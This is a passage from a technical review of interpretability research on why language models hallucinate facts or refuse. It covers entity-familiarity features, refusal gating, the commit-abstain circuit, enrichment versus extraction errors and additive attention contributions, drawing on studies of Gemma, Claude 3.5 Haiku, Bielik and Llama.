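The researchers had found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it was trained to refuse anything. The same features affect refusals in the chat model, which suggests that refusal training attached a new behaviour to an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. In the smaller Gemma 2, some of the attention heads that extract attributes, such as head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, give more weight to the last token of a known name than of an unknown one. Steering with the unknown-entity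 feature lowered this weight even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity feature raised it.

Recognising an entity makes the model less likely to refuse and lets more information flow from the name to the position where the model answers. Neither effect ensures that the model picks the right attribute. A larger attention weight scales up whatever the attention head reads from the name, so when the question is where Obama was born, it could strengthen "Chicago" along with "Honolulu".

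Asking the model whether it recognises a name is a poor substitute for reading the signal. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the known-entity feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes".

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model refuses by default. Any prompt formatted as a conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. When the prompt contains a name, its tokens also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The model gives an informative answer only if other features suppress both groups.

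The researchers asked the model two questions that differ only in the surname. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. All of these suppress the "can't answer" features. Without the conversation format, the model does not decline by default, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

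To test this account, the researchers changed the strength of the features. The unmodified model had a 99.7 per cent probability of beginning its answer about Batkin with a refusal. Raising the known-answer features to 5 times their baseline activation cut that probability to 9 per cent and made "Chess" the most probable answer, at 51 per cent. Strongly suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The known-answer features can therefore control whether the model answers, even when it has no fact to give.

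Lindsey and colleagues caution that these changes are very large compared with the features' normal activity, and that one of them did not have the predicted effect. In the Jordan prompt, raising the "can't answer" features to 20 times baseline brought the probability of a refusal to only 54 per cent, with "Basketball" still at 34 per cent. Raising the "unknown name" features by the same factor left "Basketball" at 99 per cent, and stronger settings broke the model before it refused. The researchers conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

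### A wrong paper for a well-known researcher

The same study includes an error that arose without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

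The familiarity signal explains the difference. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper by Karpathy too. It still recognised him, because it wrote that he had "authored numerous influential papers" and asked which field the user meant.

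The reverse experiment activated the known-answer features in the Batson prompt. At 5 times baseline, the model described him vaguely as a researcher and gave no title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with a book called "The Batson Principle". Activating the features allowed the model to answer, and it then made up something plausible.

The Karpathy error may have arisen in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues interpret it as a reasonable guess by a model that had already committed to answering and had information about Karpathy's field. Unlike a question about a birthplace, this one has many correct answers, so a wrong title does not have to displace a single right one. On this reading, the error is wrong-attribute recall without a failed retrieval, because the model recognised Karpathy, lacked a title or did not try to retrieve one, and gave a famous paper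 in his field.

One completion from these experiments complicates that reading. After giving the wrong title, the model qualifies its answer and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author, so it had at least one right title stored. Before naming that paper, it had written two sentences about Karpathy and deep learning, which may have made the title easier to recall. The experiments explain why the model answered at all, but they do not trace why it chose the wrong title first or whether the right one was competing with it.

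### What a stricter threshold can remove

Requiring a stronger familiarity signal before the model answers could reduce the number of errors the gate lets through, depending on how those errors are distributed.

Suppose that a model answers only when the familiarity f of the name reaches a threshold t. Of 100 answers about familiar entities, 20 are wrong, and errors are equally common at every level of familiarity. Raising t enough to block the 25 least familiar cases removes 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Of the 75 that remain, 15 are wrong, so the error rate is still 20 per cent. In symbols, for any threshold t that leaves some answers:

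P(wrong | f ≥ t) = P(wrong)

A stricter gate would reduce false statements only by making the model answer less often. If the errors were concentrated among less familiar names, the same gate would also reduce the share of answers that are wrong. The table compares evenly spread errors with an uneven case, in which the five groups of 20 answers, from least to most familiar, contain 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 errors.

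| Answers kept | Errors if spread evenly | Errors if concentrated on less familiar names |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Most familiar 80 | 16 (20%) | 12 (15%) |
| Most familiar 60 | 12 (20%) | 7 (12%) |
| Most familiar 40 | 8 (20%) | 3 (8%) |
| Most familiar 20 | 4 (20%) | 1 (5%) |

Even in the uneven case the improvement is expensive. Going from 100 answers to 20 removes 19 errors and 61 correct answers.

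If the gate depends only on the entity's name, no threshold can separate a model's correct answers about that entity from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives Obama's profession correctly but his birthplace wrongly. Both answers have the same f, so any threshold either keeps both or blocks both. A stricter gate can selectively reduce only errors that vary from one entity to another.

### Familiarity and reliability in the Bielik models

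Error rates vary with familiarity, but errors remain common for the most familiar entities. Two studies by Grzegorz Brzezinka measured both familiarity and correctness, mainly in Bielik, a family of Polish language models.

The first study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to. Brzezinka read their activations at the last token of the question, before they had generated anything.

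One of the measures was how concentrated the activity was among the neurons of an MLP. If a is the list of neuron activations, then

p_i = a_i² ÷ Σ a_j²  and  IPR = Σ p_i²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how concentrated activity is across neurons. It is 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 1/1,000 if a thousand neurons share it equally. Brzezinka used the IPR or a related entropy measure, whichever did better, to separate famous from invented names, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and model. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The concentration measures also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so the signal does more than detect odd-looking names.

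To measure correctness, Brzezinka sampled five answers from each model about each famous athlete and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. The smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, and the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Some of these failures came from answers that hit a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, which ignored omissions and cut-off sentences but still counted invented major achievements as errors, the four models got all five answers right for 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes.

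Many of the errors were wrong-attribute recall. The small models typically identified the athlete but added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The familiarity signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model, which did not give five fully correct answers about any athlete.

Brzezinka also tested whether the same measurements could predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong, with inconsistent results. In the most evenly balanced comparison, with 23 athletes in the error group and 19 in the correct group, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58. In the largest model it reached 0.93, but the error group had just nine athletes. With so few cases and so many layers to choose from, a high score can arise by chance. Brzezinka concludes that the study neither demonstrated nor ruled out a reliable signal of correctness.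 The results are compatible with errors being spread evenly among very famous names, but they are only weak evidence for it.

The follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used a wider range of names, with 1,200 real Polish entities in ten equal groups ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. On a sample of the real entities, Bielik-11B answered correctly 6 per cent of the time in the least viewed group and 68 per cent in the most viewed.

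A stricter gate, which lets the model answer only about more familiar entities, reduced errors in Bielik-11B. A probe trained to separate real from invented names also distinguished entities the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right, with an AUROC of 0.76. Without a gate, the model was mostly wrong about 84 per cent of the sampled entities. When it answered only about the entities the probe ranked as most familiar, the error rate averaged 70 per cent over all possible cut-offs.

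Even in the most viewed group, nearly a third of Bielik-11B's answers were still wrong. A stricter threshold helps mostly by rejecting names that the model barely recognises, so it does little to prevent the errors that are hardest to explain, those about people as familiar as Lewandowski.

Neither study can show how errors vary between questions about the same entity, because both used only one question per entity. That question was also unusually open. It asked who someone is, so a model could leave out details, such as a birthplace, that a direct question would require it to give. Error rates might be quite different for questions about a single attribute.

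### A familiarity signal without a gate

A model can have a clear familiarity signal and still fail to refuse when it doesn't know an entity. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who do not exist, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B still refused many times when Brzezinka gave it the same prompts. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

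Gemma-4-12B answered correctly all five times for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. For at least 28 of them, it neither refused every time nor answered correctly every time. Brzezinka chose names that should be familiar to a Polish model, so some were probably only half familiar to Gemma. That makes them a rare test of the middle range of familiarity that Ferrando and colleagues left out, where even a working gate let many wrong answers through.

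Brzezinka's follow-up tested whether familiarity affects these refusals by steering Gemma-4-12B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations for famous athletes and for obscure and invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing them the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then fluently made up biographies. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and mostly produced nonsense.

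These results extend the Gemma 2 findings to a newer model. Like the earlier interventions, they show that familiarity can control refusal, but not how much it does when the model runs without steering. Brzezinka steered the model at every position during generation, and used the same athletes from which the direction had been derived.

### Does the gate also depend on the question?

The argument about thresholds assumes that the gate depends only on the entity. This often has to be true of a signal at the last token of the name, because attention cannot use later tokens. In "Obama was born in the city of", the relation comes after the name, so it cannot influence the signal. In "Where was Obama born?", part of the relation comes before the name and could influence it. At the end of either prompt, where the model starts its answer, both the name and the relation are available. A gate at that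 position could open for Obama's profession and close for an obscure detail of his childhood.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as active when a user asks about people or things that the model is likely to know about. That activity could depend on the entity, the question or both. They asked which sport Batkin and Jordan play, and asked for a paper by Karpathy and one by Batson, but they did not ask both questions about any one person, so their results do not show which explanation is right. The features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, either because Jordan is better known or because his sport is easier to recall than the title of a paper. Asking for Karpathy's profession and then for one of his papers would separate these two explanations.

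Brzezinka's follow-up provides better evidence that gates respond to something besides familiarity. Gemma-4-12B refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal in the middle layers hardly predicted which ones the model would refuse (AUROC of about 0.6), while activations in later layers predicted it well (0.96 to 0.98). So some other information affects the decision, although the study does not show that it concerns the particular fact requested.

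Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that may carry such information. They looked at questions that chat models had answered instead of refusing, and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. They read the activations at a token between the question and the answer, where both the name and the relation can have an effect. In Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

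This uncertainty feature is a better candidate for catching wrong attributes than the known-entity feature, but it is far from sufficient. Given a random correct answer and a random error, it would rank the correct answer as more doubtful about 27 per cent of the time. The dataset also includes known and unknown entities, so part of the feature's performance may come from distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers about the same entity. The researchers had also removed all refusals, so every error in the test was one that the feature had failed to prevent.

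### When the signal to abstain is too weak

Even if a model's activations carry a warning, it may be too weak to stop an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

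If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models distinguished the two. But Δ was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

Because every attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream, the researchers could split Δ into the contributions of these components. They found that a small set, typically about 5 per cent of the components, has the most influence on the decision. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act later. The contributions favoured an answer through roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, both when the model rightly abstained and when it wrongly answered. In the runs that ended in abstention,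 they then turned sharply against answering. In the runs that ended in a wrong answer, they kept favouring an answer until about 90 per cent of the way through, and the late correction was too small to prevent the error.

Interventions partly support this account. Doubling or tripling the strength of the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions but also increased refusals of answerable ones. Removing them turned 17.1 per cent of abstentions into answers and 7.8 per cent of answers into abstentions. Removing the components that favour answering also turned far more abstentions into answers than the reverse, when it should have done the opposite. Dividing the components into these two types therefore simplifies what they do.

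This account seems to conflict with the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model refuses by default unless recognising the entity suppresses the refusal. Both could be right, since the two studies used different models, methods and kinds of question. In both accounts, the model answers when the influences in favour of answering outweigh those against, and it can give a false answer even when some internal activity opposes it.

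Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether to answer, based on these components' contributions. It was right 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of Δ, and it cut mistaken refusals from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The components therefore carry information that the model does not fully use in its own decision.

In these tests, a model should have abstained only on the unanswerable questions. Some had no definite answer, some were about a passage that lacked the necessary information, and the rest required several steps of reasoning with one supporting document missing. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Where Obama was born is an answerable question about a familiar person, so it may do little to trigger the components that favour abstaining, and strengthening them might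 not prevent the error.

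## At which stage of recall does the error arise?

In the three-step account of recall, a wrong birthplace for Obama could come from a fault in enrichment, extraction, or the transfer of information between them. Each fault should produce a different pattern in the model's activity.

If the early layers load too little information, the activation at "Obama" may represent a politician with ties to Chicago but contain nothing about Honolulu. Later layers would then have little information for finding the right city, and replacing the activation with a more complete one should correct the answer.

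Alternatively, the activation may contain Honolulu, but the attention heads at the end of the prompt read too little from the name to retrieve it. The model would then rely on the wording of the question and might give any plausible city. Blocking attention to the name would hardly change such an answer.

In an extraction failure, the subject information arrives but the heads extract the wrong part of it. This fits "Chicago" best, since that answer depends strongly on who Obama is. The same error could occur even if the heads were working normally, if the relation were badly represented at the end of the prompt, for instance as any city connected with Obama.

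Dividing hallucinations into associated and unassociated ones gives a rough first estimate of where errors arise. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, 16 per cent of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers were associated hallucinations, which fit an extraction failure. In the other 84 per cent, either the model retrieved little information about the subject or little of that information reached the point where it produces the answer. Blocking attention cannot distinguish between these two cases.

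### Enrichment errors and extraction errors

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to separate the stages in three older models: Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 80,000 fill-in prompts that each had one right answer, such as the country a given capital belongs to. They took the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer and counted it as an error if it was not the start of the right answer.

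They classified the errors with the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues had used to read activations as ranked vocabulary tokens. They applied it to every MLP output at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers. If the answer never reached the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they labeled the case an enrichment error. If it did, they concluded that the model had loaded the attribute but failed to select it, and labeled the case an extraction error.

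| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The extraction errors look more like wrong-attribute recall than the enrichment errors do. In extraction errors, the subject tends to be strongly linked to both the right and the wrong answer, but more strongly to the wrong one. Enrichment errors tend to involve little-known subjects and often produce nonsensical answers.

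The exact shares depend heavily on the test. With 32 layers, a right answer has 32 chances to reach the top 1 per cent. If its ranks were random and independent, it would succeed at least once in

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27 per cent

of cases. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that a generous test can label some errors as extraction errors when the model has loaded nothing useful. A high rank also shows only that the subject has a link to the answer. "Honolulu" could rank highly at Obama's name without anything in the activation marking it as his birthplace.

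The lens can err in the other direction if it reads a model's activations poorly. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes more enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge than the newer models. However, GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia on these prompts, so its activations may instead be harder for the lens to read.

The researchers then tested whether these components affect the errors. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors and kept only the noise that made the right answer more likely than the model's wrong one. They swapped single activations between the noisy run and the original run, and measured how much the relative likelihood of the two answers changed. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject tokens for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt for extraction errors.

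Adding noise gives better evidence than the lens alone, because it changes the model's activity. But random noise carries no information about the right answer, so it probably helps by weakening the link between the subject and the wrong answer. If so, the noisy run is not an example of successful recall. Noise failed to reverse the model's preference in 86 per cent of enrichment errors and 45 per cent of extraction errors. That fits with the model scoring the right answer almost as high as the wrong one in extraction errors, though it doesn't show which component first went wrong.

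Yu and colleagues also designed a training method around the two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer, y, at the output. Their method adds a term for the intermediate layers:

L = −Σ log p_MLP(y) − Σ log [p_attention(y) ÷ p_attention(y′)]

Here y′ is the model's wrong answer, and the probabilities come from applying the logit lens to the MLP and attention outputs in chosen layers. Minimising L pushes the MLPs to promote the right answer and the attention heads to favour it over the wrong one.

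The researchers trained each model on questions it had got wrong and tested it on paraphrases. On Natural Questions, accuracy reached 47.6 per cent for Llama-2 (41.8 after ordinary fine-tuning), 46.9 for Pythia (37.9) and 43.8 for GPT-J (34.4). The models also kept 89 to 96 per cent of the answers they had originally got right. For two of the three models, the method did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

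These gains are useful, but the training supplied the right answers to the test questions, so a model could improve by learning facts it had never stored. To show that the choice of components mattered, one would have to apply the same extra term to other layers and find that it helped less.

### The same fact under two prompts

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that ask for the same fact but get different answers, which avoids the question of whether the model had stored the fact. For *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, they wrote up to four prompts for each relation, about 30,000 in all, and gave them to the chat version of Llama-2-7B. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from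 the biographical information provided.

The researchers tracked the right answer through the model's 32 layers under both the successful and the failed prompt, and the wrong answer under the failed prompt. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer and is more reliable for early layers.

Under successful prompts, the probability of the right answer stays near zero in the early layers, rises steeply around layer 20 and remains high, but under failed prompts it usually stays low throughout. For each relation, the researchers found the layer before the output at which the right answer was most often the top-ranked token. Averaged over relations, the right answer ranked first at that layer in 78 per cent of cases under successful prompts and 31 per cent under failed ones. It ranked in the top five in 93 per cent of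 cases under successful prompts and 57 per cent under failed ones.

So in most failures the right answer never ranks first at any layer, which fits a fault during or before extraction. In others, it ranks first in the middle layers, but later layers suppress it. These errors arise after extraction, a possibility the three-step account leaves out. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this suppression to late MLPs, which lower the right answer's score and raise the wrong one's. Yu and colleagues instead emphasize upper attention heads. Both could be true if attention fails to supply the right answer and MLPs then strengthen another.

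When the researchers set attention and MLP outputs to zero one at a time, the outputs at the subject's position mattered much less to failed answers than to successful ones. Of their results, this comes closest to showing that the model had not passed on subject information. They interpret it as a problem with how the model processes the query early on.

However, in a sample of about 200 of these failures, only just over half named a wrong entity. The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text. The reply about Isaac Barrow expresses uncertainty and could follow almost any name, so it is unsurprising that the subject's position has little effect on it.

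This mixture also affects another finding, that wrong answers appear in the tuned lens from the earliest layers, as if the model had guessed before processing the question. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that very common tokens dominate early layers under that lens, whatever the model finally outputs. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third at the output. A reply that starts with "not" would therefore show up early because "not" is common.

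Gupta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using Gemini 2.5 to remove wrong outputs that didn't state a fact. In four models, correct answers of two or three tokens needed more layers, on average, than correct single-token ones, mainly because their first token emerged later. Wrong answers did not show this difference. The researchers suggest that a model needs less computation to begin stating a wrong fact. But the right and wrong answers came from different questions, which might also explain the result.

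Behavioural tests also suggest that many errors arise at the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports tests of 16 open models on English questions with multi-token answers. Supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random, incorrect and generic openings did not help. The first token narrows the choice, so the models may have guessed some of the corrected answers. But they continued a correct opening more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability, even when the correct opening was not among their top candidates. Trying different first letters without knowing the answer gained little, because the models favoured their own wrong start.

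For frontier models, all the evidence on this question is behavioural. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors to recall failures rather than missing facts, but a recall failure could come from enrichment, transfer or extraction. Even an enrichment error does not imply that the fact is missing from the parameters, since the early layers may fail to load it.

### Several routes to the same fact

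Locating an error at one stage is easiest if each fact follows one fixed route through the model. Hochman and colleagues found that facts seldom do so in LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The first step was to find where the model finishes processing the subject. The activation at "Merkel" after a given layer was fed unchanged to all the later layers. The earliest layer for which the model still answered "German" marks the end of the necessary processing.

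They then looked for the layers that the model needs before that point. They passed the activation at "Merkel" through a few chosen layers and replaced the activations in the layers between them with those from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German" and not "English", it did not need the real activations in those other layers. By skipping as many layers as possible at each step, they found a route from which they could remove nothing more. They then repeated the search without requiring the route to end so early, to see if the model could compute the same fact another way.

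| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the main route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main route, in layers | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative route, in layers | 9.5 | 10.5 |

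(The lengths count the initial token vector as a layer.)

The researchers also joined the start of one route to the end of another, which produced at least one working combination for 35.4 per cent of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8 per cent in Qwen. They did not try every set of layers, so there are probably more routes than they found.

Further interventions showed that enrichment and transfer overlap. When the researchers followed the main route but replaced its final activation, and all later ones at the subject, with another entity's, the model no longer gave the right answer in more than 99 per cent of cases, so the final activation is necessary. It is often not sufficient, however. When they supplied it to all later layers but replaced everything before it with another entity's activations, LLaMA failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56.1 per cent. In those cases, later positions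 also need information from the subject while the model is still processing it. An error in one of these layers could therefore count as a failure to load the fact, a failure to pass it on, or both.

Redundancy also makes it harder to infer an error's origin from a successful repair. Suppose researchers change the output of layer 6 at "Obama", and the model's answer changes from "Chicago" to "Honolulu". Layer 6 may have failed, or it may have worked normally while layer 4 failed, and the change gave the model another way to reach the right answer. Changing the layer that did fail may have no effect if later layers still push the output towards "Chicago". Because components add their contributions to a common total, a change at any of several places might be enough to alter the answer.

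The measured location also depends on the method. Hochman and colleagues tried feeding skipped layers an earlier activation of the same subject instead of an activation from another entity. The main routes hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative routes ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9.

Enrichment and extraction could still be broad kinds of failure, but this evidence weakens the claim that an error belongs to a particular layer or component. However, Hochman and colleagues did not study wrong answers, and they say it is unclear whether models use the alternative routes in ordinary runs. If models don't use them, a single early fault could still cause an error even though another route exists.

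### Importance for recall and the cause of an error

The broad division between early and late processing also appears in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced recall in four models, including Dream, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In all four, restoring activity had the largest effects in the MLPs at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and in attention at the answer position in the upper layers.

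Results of this kind show that these components matter for recall. To show that one of them caused a particular error, researchers would need to compare a run that gave the wrong answer with a closely matched run that gave the right one. The component would have to behave differently in the two runs. Copying its activity from the right run into the wrong one should correct the answer, and copying it the other way should produce the same wrong answer. Changes of similar size elsewhere should have less effect.

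Neither 2024 study meets this standard. Yu and colleagues swapped activations, but they created their comparison run by adding noise. Jiang and colleagues compared natural pairs of right and wrong runs, but they read activations and set them to zero rather than copying them from one run to the other.

Studies that use sparse autoencoder features face the same problem. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, attributed errors in Gemma-2-9B to a small set of features. They first found the layers in which activity during wrong answers moved furthest from its average during right ones, mostly late in the model. They then scored every feature in those layers:

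C = a × d · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and u_wrong and u_right are the directions that raise the scores of the two answers. A positive C means the feature directly favours the wrong answer. They selected the 100 features with the largest scores, out of 131,072, and described them as "mechanistically responsible" for the errors.

The score doesn't establish that conclusion. When a model gives a wrong answer, something near the output must favour that answer, so a search for features that favour it will nearly always find some. Those features may only be passing on a mistake made much earlier. For instance, if the activation at "Obama" contained Chicago but not Honolulu, late features for Chicago would score highly even though they were working correctly.

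Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested such claims on two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They selected features that predicted errors, excluded those that mainly tracked the question's format or topic, then changed the rest one at a time and checked the answers.

Of 41,280 interventions on the question or the answer options, 35 turned a wrong answer into the right one and 36 did the reverse. Intervening on the selected features corrected 0.19 per cent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for randomly chosen active features. The selected features therefore have some influence, but intervening on them rarely corrects an error.

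The researchers also adapted the *HalluSAE* method to their models. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random features. Changing one of its features shifted the score gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one about seven times as much as changing a random feature. Yet only 5 of 3,650 such changes corrected a wrong answer, and 9 made a correct answer wrong. A feature can evidently have a large effect on a model's scores without causing its mistakes.

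Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report that 95.5 per cent of the *HalluSAE* features failed their check for format and topic effects. This is weaker evidence against the features than it appears, because a feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, about 59 per cent of all features would fail. In addition, a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so answering it is quite different from recalling a birthplace.

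Changing one feature at a time may also be too weak a test. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) studied errors they had created themselves, so they knew the cause. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, made many similar edits, and compared attribution graphs from before and after the edits. Changing a single feature rarely affected the answer much, but changing groups of features did. Activating the top 5 per cent of the features that had appeared after an edit raised the score of the new, false answer by 9.98, while activating an equal number of features chosen for their overall influence raised it by 5.90.

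The effects were widespread even though the cause was known. Over 500 edits, about 14 per cent of the features in the edited model's graph gained more activity than unrelated prompts would explain. The graphs also became less accurate for the edited facts, because the tool that produces them was trained on the original model. A planted error is also more like a false fact learned from bad data than a failure to recall a fact the model knows.

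Attribution graphs of natural errors would be more informative, but the Karpathy experiments by Lindsey and colleagues do not show where the model's choice of title went wrong. Extraction errors would be especially hard to trace with attribution graphs, because the graphs do not explain attention patterns.

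## Why does a wrong association beat the right fact?

When the activation at "Obama" contains both Honolulu and Chicago, the model wrongly answers Chicago if that city has the higher score at the end of the prompt. This may happen because of how the model adds up evidence from different parts of the question. It may also happen because Chicago appears near Obama's name more often than Honolulu does in the training text, or because the model learned from that text to respond to the rest of the question and ignore the word "born". These explanations are compatible, since patterns in the training text could determine the scores that the model adds up.

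### Adding up separate contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, measured how much each attention head raises or lowers the score of a possible answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could also split a head's effect into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and a small, hand-written set of prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

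Some attention heads, called subject heads, read mainly from the subject and promote facts about it whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many answers of the right type (here, countries), almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the end of the prompt also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

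The model adds up support from several components, so no single one has to produce the answer alone. For Jordan, subject heads promote both basketball and the USA, relation heads promote the USA along with other countries, and only the USA gets support from both kinds of head. The paper compares this to a test for divisibility by 6 in which a number gets one point if it is divisible by 2, another if it is divisible by 3, and passes if its total exceeds 1.5.

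The same addition can produce a wrong answer even when every component works normally. The scores in this example are invented.

| Possible answer | Score from the subject | Score from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Honolulu | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| president | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Paris | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The subject heads promote things connected with Obama, and the relation heads promote cities. Chicago gets the highest total score, even though neither group ranks it first. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so a lead of one point makes Chicago about 2.7 times as likely as Honolulu.

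Now suppose the prompt asks where Obama began his political career, and the correct answer is Chicago. If the model's components add the same number of points to each city for both questions, the model must give the same answer to both. To answer both correctly, it needs at least one component that responds to the combination of subject and relation. For example, a mixed head could add 1.5 points to Honolulu only when the question is about Obama's birth. Subject heads could also contribute, because how much they attend to the subject sometimes depends on the relation.

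Simple addition should therefore work well when a subject has only one fact of the right type, such as one sport, and less well when it has several. For example, a person's birthplace and workplace are both cities, and the fathers, mothers and spouses in Cheang and colleagues' tests are all people. This prediction is an inference from the account, since Chughtai and colleagues did not study errors. They did find that other facts about the subject, and other answers of the right type, often rank high among the model's candidates.

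*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines questions in which the candidate answers are all of the same type and a date determines which one is valid, as the year would determine which club a footballer played for. In four open models, the date affects the answer by two routes. In one, it changes the representation of the subject to fit that year. In the other, information about the date goes directly to the last position, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. For most questions, the models use both routes, and the two contributions add up. So models have ways to choose between answers of the same type, although this evidence also comes from questions that the models answered correctly.

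This kind of help may be greater for some relations than for others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated the information specific to that relation is in individual attention heads.

### How often the words appear together

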